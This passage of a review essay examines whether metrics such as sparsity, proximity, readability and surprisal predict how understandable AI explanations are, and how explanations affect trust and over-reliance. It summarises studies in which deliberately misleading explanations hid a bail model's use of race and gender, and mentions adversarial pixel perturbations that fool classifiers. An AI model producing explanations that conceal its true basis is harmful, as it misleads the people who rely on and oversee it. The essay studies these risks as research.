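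The sample of 85 counterfactuals was also too small to rule out modest relationships, since an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, and most of their models predicted ratings of new counterfactuals worse than guessing the average. In the example they describe in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best model used three metrics and explained 33 percent of the variation. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

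Other studies suggest that people do not simply prefer the smallest change. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings from 206 people and found that their satisfaction with a counterfactual seemed to be independent of how complex they thought it was. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a study in which people appeared to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features. People in these studies were judging quality rather than effort, and someone might happily read a longer explanation because it seems more complete.

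Another weakness of distance appears in Warren and her co-authors' own experiment, in which 127 people predicted whether an app would judge drinkers to be over the legal limit for driving. In a test without feedback, people were more accurate when they had to consider the drinker's gender or whether the drinker's stomach was full than when they had to consider body weight or drinking time. A measure that scales every feature by its range treats a change from an empty to a full stomach as the largest possible change, and a few extra kilograms as a small one. The distance may therefore be largest for the features that people find easiest to think about. People were more accurate on these features whether or not they had seen counterfactuals, so the advantage seems to come from the features themselves. The reason may be that gender and stomach fullness each had only two possible values in the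 study, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60.

### The effort of following the advice

A counterfactual can be easy to understand but hard to act on. "With a master's degree, you would have been approved" changes one feature and takes a few seconds to read, but earning the degree could take years. Much of the research on counterfactuals is about the effort of acting on them, a topic known as algorithmic recourse, and its results provide little evidence about readability.

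Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a lender had rejected them and to choose between two ways of getting approved. In a pilot study, 20 people each considered 20 such pairs. They chose the option with the better proximity in 63.81 percent of cases and the sparser one in about 69 percent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had picked pairs in which ordinary proximity disagreed with a version that gave more weight to features they thought were hard to change. Participants mostly rejected these weights, and their comments showed that they also disagreed with each other. For example, one preferred changing jobs to borrowing less.

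In the main study, 41 people each had two interviews. The first used 25 choices to estimate a weight for how difficult each person found it to change each feature. In the second, people chose options that were closer according to their own weights 80.2 percent of the time. The interviewers also gradually increased the size of a requested change until the person refused it or switched to the alternative. One participant would not accept an income increase of more than 20 percent, because that would mean changing jobs.

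The researchers combined these findings into a two-stage model. The model first discards any option that asks for more than the person would accept. It then picks the one with the lowest weighted distance:

weighted proximity = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ÷ rangeᵢ

Suppose the loan applicant finds it three times as hard to reduce debt as to raise income. The weighted distance is 0.10 for earning $12,000 more and 3 × 0.067 = 0.20 for owing $12,000 less, so the model predicts that the applicant will choose to raise income. But earning $12,000 more is a 30 percent increase. If the applicant would not accept an increase of more than 20 percent, the first stage of the model rules out that option, and the model predicts that the applicant will reduce debt.

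This model correctly predicted 84.37 percent of choices, but that figure isn't directly comparable with 63.81 percent because the two come from different people and different choices. The 84.37 percent represents 27 correct predictions out of 32, the only cases in which both options were acceptable. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they also tested the model on data from the study that had led to it.

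The researchers asked people which advice they would accept or be willing to act on, which doesn't measure how well they understood it. Someone can understand advice to get another degree and still refuse to follow it. Only one part of the study concerned reading effort. The researchers suspected that people would prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 a month instead of $5,257.29, because they are easier to process. People chose the round number in 50.64 percent of cases, about as often as chance would predict. Rounding also changed how much the person had to earn, so this was not a pure test of readability, but participants' comments suggested that they cared about the amount rather than how it looked.

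Distance may not be a good guide to whether people will act on a suggested change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, found no correlation between the distance of a suggested change and whether their 362 participants accepted it. Participants were most willing to act at the smallest distance, but their willingness was about the same at all larger distances. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, note that nobody had seriously benchmarked the formulas meant to measure the effort of following such advice, either computationally or with people.

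### Tiny changes that explain nothing

Readers can see every change in the loan and Alien Zoo examples, but an image classifier can change its answer after an alteration too small for people to notice. Security researchers study such alterations, called adversarial perturbations, as a way of fooling AI systems. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change to an image that alters its classification is "a counterfactual by a different name". This change satisfies their objective, but a person comparing the two images can't see any difference.

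In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 7.84, and few people would notice. Drawing a new stroke by turning 20 pixels from black to white gives a distance of 20. Proximity therefore ranks the less noticeable change as the better explanation. Sparsity, which counts changed pixels, favours the stroke, but it is not reliable either, because attackers have also fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel. Both kinds of attack make a change that is small on one of the measures but teaches the reader nothing about what the classifier mistook for what.

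People who correct such images themselves make quite different changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misclassified. When the classifier had labelled a 5 as a 3, for example, the students used a digital pen and eraser to help it recognise the 5. The researchers compared these edits with counterfactuals from four algorithms, including the one by Wachter and colleagues.

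The students made larger changes than three of the four algorithms. This was true even of the half who were told to make the smallest possible change, though their edits were smaller than the other students'. The researchers averaged the students' edits for each digit before measuring the distance, which can only have made the human changes look smaller. The students' edited digits also looked more like typical examples of the correct number. In a pilot study with five people and 30 drawings of objects, the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom. Participants corrected the drawing by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

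Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer meaningful edits to minimal ones. The experiment supports this as a description of what people draw, but nobody tested whether other people found the drawings easier to understand. The students were trying to help a program and do not seem to have seen how it responded to their edits, so they might sensibly have made large changes because they did not know how much was enough. It is also hard to change hundreds of pixels by one percent with a pen.

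One way to handle the adversarial image is to measure change in features that people recognise instead of in pixels. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) calls a counterfactual understandable if it changes only a few features in "an interpretable latent space", an internal description of the image whose features make sense to a person. Adding rotor blades could then count as one change, however many pixels it affected.

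Searching a latent space does not guarantee a good counterfactual, though. Revise, one of the algorithms in the digit study, searches the latent space of a model that generates images, and its changes were about as large as the students'. But the classifier's average confidence in the correct digit was 0.33 for Revise's images, compared with 0.94 for the students' edits, and Revise failed to produce a counterfactual for many of the drawings. Even when the search succeeds, a small distance in latent space makes an explanation easier to follow only if the reader would recognise the features that change.

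## Familiar words, features and expectations

Readers need to recognise the features in any explanation, not only in a counterfactual, and explanations of the same size can differ greatly in how familiar their features are. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give two explanations of a model's prediction that a 40-year-old man smokes. One cites his gender, age, waist measurement, fasting blood sugar and LDL, a type of cholesterol. The other cites his gender, age, triglycerides (fats in the blood), and GTP and ALT, two liver enzymes. Both list five features, so a count scores them equally, but most lay readers would have to look up GTP and ALT. A liver specialist would not, and might take in the two enzyme levels as a single chunk, the state of the man's liver. In *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and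 Roy (2025) suggest that measures of memory load should consider how familiar the elements of a text are as well as how many there are.

### Vocabulary, format and conclusion

GTP is a vocabulary problem in which the reader lacks the concept behind the term. An explanation can also use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar format. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) gives the example of a car that displays its speed as 212,085 furlongs per fortnight. A driver who understands speed would still have to calculate that this is about 127 kilometres per hour.

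*Improving Explanations* has a more realistic example, based on data from a phone company. Before training their models, Rossberg and colleagues split each feature with several categories into separate yes-or-no features, a common step called one-hot encoding. In one of the resulting explanations, a customer's two-year contract is a reason to expect the customer to stay, but the contract being "not Month-to-month" is a reason to expect the customer to leave. Every word is ordinary, but a reader who has never heard of one-hot encoding will wonder how the same contract can count both ways.

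An explanation's conclusion can also be familiar. Suppose the rejected loan applicant has always assumed that lenders care most about debt. "We rejected you mainly because of your debt" would be very easy to read but false, because debt accounts for only 5 of the 29 points that separate the applicant from the average, less than any other input. Even if it were true, it would tell the applicant nothing new. A good proxy should therefore score explanations higher for familiar vocabulary and formats but not for familiar conclusions, which is difficult because most measures of familiarity count both.

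### Asking people which features they understand

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire about single input features, such as debt, body mass index or tumour stage. People rate eight statements about a numerical feature, or nine about a categorical one, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The feature's score is the average rating. To choose the statements, the researchers recruited 1,440 people, who each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring.

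The answers fell into two groups. The first concerns the feature's own vocabulary and format, with statements such as "I know what this feature measures" and "I can understand the scale (units) of the feature." The three statements in the second group are that the feature is important for the outcome, that a model should use it to predict the outcome, and that its influence is fair. The researchers include these because understanding a feature involves seeing why a model would use it. But these statements measure whether people approve of the feature, and someone can know exactly why a lender uses postcodes and still object. The researchers themselves had rejected a focus group's suggestion about rating fairness because they considered it unrelated to understanding.

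This could affect which features a designer chooses. Suppose an applicant gives "postcode" 5 on all five statements about the feature itself, but 1 on the other three. The average is 28 ÷ 8 = 3.5. The same applicant only half understands "credit utilisation" and gives it 3 on the first five statements, but trusts that it matters and gives it 5 on the other three. The average is 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75, so the half-understood feature scores higher. Reporting a separate average for each group of statements would avoid this. The scale also measures how well people think they understand a feature, and they may understand it less well than they think.

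*Improving Explanations* used the scale to build models with more understandable features. The researchers found the ten most informative features in each dataset, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a model on those. Three of the four new models were less accurate than models trained on the five most informative features, by at most 1.5 percentage points. The understandability scores came from only 54 people. One result suggests why format matters. The hardest feature to understand in the smoking data was hearing in the left ear, and the researchers suspect that people understood the words but not the units.

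Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations on readers in a larger follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They collected about 30 ratings per feature and again trained models on five features. Choosing understandable features changed balanced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Limiting the smoking model to five features seems to have reduced accuracy far more, since a model with all 24 features averaged 83.1 percent and both five-feature models scored about 75.5 percent.

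Sixty people then compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the explanation with more understandable features an estimated 64.5 percent of the time for the phone company and about 71.5 percent for smoking. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a quality scale from 10 to 50. The average differences were 1.03 and 0.08 points, neither significant. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a direct comparison is more sensitive. But nobody tested what readers had learned. People may also have preferred some explanations because the features seemed like sensible reasons, not because the words were clearer.

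### Scoring the words

For explanations in prose, the most widely used measures of difficulty are readability formulas. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the US school grade at which pupils should be able to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Your income is too low" has five words and six syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1.2 − 15.59 = 0.52. "Your FICO is too low" gets the same grade. FICO is the brand name of an American credit score, and readers who don't know it cannot understand the sentence, even though its words are short.

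Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

The probability usually comes from a language model. Suppose a model gives "income" a probability of 1/8 after "Your", and "FICO" a probability of 1/1,024. Their surprisals are 3 bits and 10 bits. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds to reading time, people will spend 28 milliseconds longer on "FICO" than on "income".

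That calculation assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so halving a word's probability always adds the same amount of time. A fall in probability from 0.1 to 0.05 should then add as much time as a fall from 1 to 0.5, as the review *Prediction in reading* notes. Good evidence supports this assumption. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) traces that evidence from early English studies by Smith and Levy to later work with other languages and methods. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to five language families, and *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) found support for the same relationship across several reading datasets.

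Surprisal also tended to predict reading ease better than readability formulas did. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tracked the eyes of 638 adults as they read 162 newspaper paragraphs, each in either its original form or a version simplified by language teachers. The researchers tested how well the change in a readability score between the two versions of a paragraph predicted the change in how long people looked at words, how many they skipped and how often they looked back. Comparing versions of the same paragraph kept the topic constant. Traditional formulas, commercial scoring systems and language models acting as graders all predicted the changes poorly. Average word length, word frequency and surprisal usually did as well or better, and surprisal tended to do best.

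The formulas capture some information about vocabulary, because long words tend to be rare. Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, calculates that one Flesch-Kincaid grade corresponds to about 0.26 bits per word if sentence length stays the same. The typical word therefore becomes about a sixth less common with each grade, which is close to the rate at which children's vocabulary grows. But this calculation is based on how common words are in the language as a whole, and a loan officer may use a generally rare term every day.

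Surprisal has a similar problem. A language model is trained on the jargon of many professions, so it may easily predict a term that a lay reader has never seen. Recent models that predict text more accurately have tended to fit human reading times less well, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a reader. A delay of 28 milliseconds also doesn't reflect the difficulty of an unknown word, which might send someone to a dictionary or make them give up.

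Surprisal also tends to be lower for explanations with familiar conclusions. If a lender of subsidised loans rejects someone for earning too much, "Your income is too high" is the correct explanation. "Too low" would probably be more predictable under a language model, so the false explanation would score as easier to read. A designer can use surprisal to choose between two wordings of the same reason, but should not use it to choose the reason.

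### Concepts that people and models share

A familiar concept can make even a very complicated algorithm easy to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict such an algorithm only if it is available, compact and aligned. They tested the idea on algorithms that rank social media posts.

| Property | Meaning | A ranking that lacks only this property |
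|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes easily to mind in that setting | Number of first-person pronouns |
| Compact | People can treat the behaviour as one chunk | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way | Likes, with random errors added to the counts |

The researchers assigned 1,250 people to 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 people to each. Participants looked at a feed of political posts and tried to work out what determined the order. They practised choosing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback, and then took a test without feedback, on which guessing would score about 50 percent.

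Participants averaged 85 percent with the five algorithms that had all three properties and 54 percent with the other 20. They scored 79.6 percent on the least predictable of the five and 61.6 percent on the most predictable of the others. Complexity made much less difference. For example, people could predict a ranking by writing quality, which the large language model GPT-4o had judged, but not one by a simple count of first-person pronouns.

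Participants struggled mostly with finding the right concept. Those who described the algorithm completely correctly got 97.5 percent of predictions right, while those whose descriptions were completely wrong averaged 55 percent. Wrong guesses tended to involve familiar features. When likes, views and other signs of engagement played no part in the ranking, 44 percent of participants still thought they did.

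The results support the theory, but the experiment favoured it in some ways. The researchers decided which algorithms had each property, and the random errors that made some rankings unaligned also limited how well anyone could predict them. People could also make accurate predictions with a wrong idea of how an algorithm worked. In the test for the ranking by likes, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answers.

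For explanations, the most important detail is that participants had to discover each concept without help. Few people would think of counting first-person pronouns, but anyone told this rule could apply it. Naming a concept can therefore make it available, but it cannot make an algorithm aligned, and a familiar name may hide the misalignment. "Low writing quality" is easy to read, but it will mislead an author whose idea of good writing differs from the model's criteria.

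Researchers can also make the features inside a model match human concepts more closely. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (ICLR 2026) compared three image models: DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match people's judgements of which images are similar, and the newer DINOv3. The adjusted model's features were significantly more interpretable than those of the other two. They also tended to respond to smaller areas of an image and to be less visually rich, so the adjustment may have removed some detail as well as making the rest easier to recognise. The comparison covers only one family of models and does not establish why the adjustment helped. *Improving Explanations* took a similar approach with tabular data, changing the model to suit its readers.

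*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to score such features using human data. People look at images that strongly activate a feature and describe in their own words what they have in common, and software measures how well each description matches the images. A feature scores high if people can describe it accurately. This tests recognition more directly than asking people whether they understand, though a feature could still be useful to a reader who has no word for it.

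### Agreeing with a reader who is wrong

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) warned that evaluations by human readers can reward an explanation for matching what the readers already believe, even if it becomes less faithful as a result. Herman suggested making this preference explicit by adding a term to the quantity that an algorithm minimises when it searches for an explanation:

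C · Σ (y_user − ŷ_expl)²

Here y_user is the output the reader expects for an input, ŷ_expl is the output the explanation predicts, and Σ sums the squared differences between them over all inputs. C is user conviction, the reader's tendency to trust their own judgement over the explanation, and ranges from 0 to 1.

The loan model gave the rejected applicant 28 points. Suppose a loan officer is sure that such an applicant should get 40, and has a conviction of 0.5. If e is the score that the explanation predicts, adding Herman's term to the squared error against the model gives:

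(28 − e)² + 0.5 × (40 − e)²

This is smallest when e is 32, so the best explanation by this measure predicts a score that the model did not give. With a conviction of 0, e would be 28, and with a conviction of 1, it would be 34. The stronger the officer's conviction, the further the explanation moves from the truth, although confident and mistaken readers most need correcting.

Herman presents the term as a way to control an otherwise hidden bias, not as a recommendation to flatter readers. When people simply choose the explanation they like better, nobody knows how much of their preference comes from agreement. With an explicit term, a designer can see how much weight agreement gets and reduce it. Herman calls explanations that sacrifice some faithfulness to suit readers "persuasive".

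The Feature Understandability Scale carries the same risk if designers apply it after training a model. Rossberg and colleagues chose features before training, so their models used only features that people had rated highly. A lender that used the scores to edit explanations of an existing model could leave out postcodes because applicants disliked them, even though the model still used them.

### Teaching readers new concepts

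Most of this work takes readers' concepts as fixed. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) formally requires that the user have a fixed vocabulary, that the model use each concept with the same meaning as the user, and that it combine concepts only in ways the user can reason about. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) also ties interpretability to the reader's vocabulary, but says slight differences in meaning are unlikely to do much harm.

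These requirements protect readers from jargon, but a model may rely on a pattern that people have no word for. A designer must then stop the model from using the pattern or describe it with the nearest familiar term, which could mislead. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues for teaching people the missing concept instead. Ayonrinde thinks mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, concentrates on faithfulness and pays too little attention to the person receiving the explanation. The paper proposes two forms of "concept enrichment", Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, which use the AI's own representations to teach people new and useful concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with, and teaching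 would change those concepts.

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* describes systems that tried to discover chess concepts and presented each one as a set of example positions. An expert might recognise the positions as "Kings in opposition", a concept chess players already have. If no existing concept fitted, the expert could study more examples, learn to recognise the pattern and name it. Later explanations could then use the name as a single chunk.

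The experiments with imaginary aliens measured how much new names slowed people down when they first met a concept, not how much knowing the concept helped them later, so the delays are not evidence against teaching. Whether teaching is worthwhile depends largely on how often the reader will use the concept. If learning a term takes five minutes and saves ten seconds per explanation, the reader recovers the time after 30 explanations. A loan officer might read that many in a day, while an applicant with one rejection letter would be better off with a plain description. A study that times people only on their first explanation will make teaching look like wasted effort, so a fair test has to continue until they have used the concept many times.

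## Trust and the effort readers choose to spend

Readers decide how much effort to give an explanation, and a loan officer who trusts a model may not read its explanations at all. Many studies show people an explanation and then ask how much they trust the model. A designer might take a high rating as a sign that the explanation was easy to follow. Trust and ease could be linked because people trust what they understand, because people who trust a model check it less, or because easy reading makes people more trusting. Each of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

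### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is the trust people report, for instance by rating the statement "I trust this AI" from 1 to 5. Reliance is acting on the model's output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that some researchers measure trust by reliance while others use ratings, and that studies have found conflicting results on whether explanations raise trust. The two measures can give different results. A loan officer with a minute per application may accept recommendations from a model she distrusts. If her bank requires her to check every application, she may do so even when she trusts the model.

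Counting how often people agree with a model doesn't show whether they checked it. Suppose two officers each handle 100 applications, and the model is wrong about 20 of them. One officer accepts 72 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones, and the other accepts 80 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. Both agree with the model 84 percent of the time, but they differ greatly in over-reliance:

over-reliance = (wrong outputs accepted) ÷ (all wrong outputs)

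The first officer's over-reliance is 60 percent and the second's is 20 percent.

### Trust without understanding

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation that hides how a model works can lead people to trust it. They built a model to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Law students had told them such a model should consider previous jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender, and the researchers made theirs do the opposite. They then showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations in the same format, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

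| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still predict nearly all of the model's outputs if other features are correlated with race. If two inputs always have the same value, a rule that mentions only one perfectly predicts a model that uses only the other.

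Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70 and 88 percent means little, but the gap between these figures and the other two is large. The students' comments suggest they understood what they read, since their reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. Their trust was a sensible response to misleading information. Trust would also have been useless for ranking the explanations by effort, because explanations 2 and 3 were probably about equally hard to read.

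Trust also depends on what readers already know. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors heatmaps for hypothetical image classifiers. Each heatmap marked either a sensible part of the image or an irrelevant one, and came with a very high or very low faithfulness score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

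The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays, and the researchers made the students the experts on the sex of butterflies by teaching only them to tell males from females. They taught both groups to tell two butterfly species apart. The table shows how much each property raised the average recommendation. Each range covers separate comparisons, such as the effect of a sensible region at high and low faithfulness scores.

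| Participants and task | Sensible region instead of irrelevant | High faithfulness score instead of low |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: doctors, X-rays | 1.11 to 1.81 | 0.11 to 0.82 |
| Experts: students, butterfly sex | 1.05 to 1.50 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Experts: both groups, butterfly species | 0.95 to 1.63 | −0.11 to 0.30 |
| Laypeople: students, X-rays | 0 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Laypeople: doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 to 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.80 |

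The researchers conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on its faithfulness. The evidence is strong for experts, since all eight comparisons were significant, but much weaker for laypeople. Only one of the four comparisons for laypeople was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest effect of the faithfulness score on them (0.80) was about the same as its largest effect on experts (0.82). Laypeople could respond to faithfulness only because the researchers printed a faithfulness score beside the heatmap. Readers can't tell how faithful a heatmap is by looking at it, and most explanations come without a score.

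People also have trouble telling from an explanation whether a prediction is correct. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Participants found about 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing (53.6 to 67.2 percent across methods and image sets). The average for correct predictions was only about ten points higher. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, but nobody judged predictions without explanations, so some of the 60 percent may reflect a general tendency to say yes.

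In a harder task, people had to pick the correct prediction out of four, with an explanation for each. With heatmaps from GradCAM, a popular method, they chose correctly for 71 percent of the bird photographs that the model had classified correctly, but for only 26 percent of those it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. Across the studies, people rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they had seen their scores. On average, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

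An explanation may earn trust without containing useful information. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such placebo explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking an output against what they would gain by getting the answer right. A simple version of this idea is that a careful reader should check when:

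(chance that the output is wrong) × (value of catching the mistake) > cost of checking

The researchers tested their account with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall. The five studies involved 731 people in total, and some shared participants.

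| Study | What changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze | 340 | Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | Over-reliance was lower with highlighted paths in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the AI's mistakes were | 286 | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
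| 4 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more for explanations of larger mazes, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

The two bonuses illustrate the rule. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a perfect check is worth an average of $0.10 with the larger bonus (0.2 × $0.50) and $0.002 with the smaller one (0.2 × $0.01). At the studies' base pay of $12 an hour, $0.10 pays for 30 seconds of checking and $0.002 pays for 0.6 seconds. People presumably had other motives too, since a few said they enjoyed the mazes.

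The fifth study comes closest to measuring effort directly. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. The offer for the option with the explanation fell each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 credits showed how much the explanation was worth to them. Highlighted paths were worth about 19 credits more than written directions. This method could be a good way to validate other proxies because, unlike a rating, it requires people to give up credits to save effort.

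Easier explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers in these studies, the opposite of what would happen if easy reading simply made people more trusting. But a highlighted path is an unusual explanation, because anyone who follows it can see whether the answer is right. An officer can check in seconds that an applicant meets both conditions of the loan rule, but this doesn't show that the model was right to reject the application. The researchers acknowledge that many explanations, such as feature attributions, don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. The salience result also has less evidence behind it than the others, because only 15 people saw the paths that changed colour.

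The studies also suggest that reliance can change when trust does not. The researchers tried to keep trust constant by describing the AI in neutral terms, calling its answers "suggestions" and not revealing its accuracy. Over-reliance still varied with the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the bonus.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make it harder to accept an output without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared simple explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs. In one, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own decision first and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right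 ingredient 75 percent of the time.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
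| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. The designs also did not significantly improve performance across all meals. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing designs and 72 percent with simple explanations. People with forcing designs may have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

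People found forcing designs significantly more complex than simple explanations, but the differences in trust and preference were not significant overall. The averages therefore only partly support the researchers' claim that people liked the most effective designs least. The differences in trust and preference were significant among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This half rated their trust at 3.56 with forcing designs and 3.89 with simple explanations. They also benefited most from the forcing designs, even though they seem to have liked them less than other participants did.

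This study also has some of the best evidence that trust reduces checking. People who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's wrong ingredients, but trust had no significant relationship with accepting correct ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' earlier fat-content experiments, people were also worse at catching mistakes when given the explanations they trusted more. But participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so accepting the AI's suggestions may have led them to report more trust. It is also unclear how much extra effort the forcing designs caused, because people rated the task as equally difficult with and without them.

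### Explanations that language models write

Psychologists have found that when a statement is easy to process, people often take that as a sign that it is true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that this habit has become risky because AI can very easily produce fluent prose, whether or not the content is correct.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heatmaps explaining AI models, with and without descriptions written by a language model. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. Both gains appeared in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such explanations gained the most. A statistical analysis suggests that trust rose at least partly because people felt they understood more.

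This supports the idea that ease raises trust, but the text added information as well as making the charts easier to read, and either could have raised trust. People also rated their own understanding, so the study can't show whether those who trusted the model more had learned anything. Someone who simply liked the text might have given higher ratings for both trust and understanding.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured acceptance instead. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

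| What people saw with the problem | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The researchers' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning judged as accurately as those who saw both sides, and the gap between how many correct and wrong answers they accepted was just as large. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3 percent, for people who saw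 only the answer. People who saw both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

The result for full reasoning also counts against the claim that people trust what is easy to read. Participants rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for explaining how the model reached its answer, yet those who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers than those who saw only the answer. They may have taken the amount of work the model showed as a sign of its competence.

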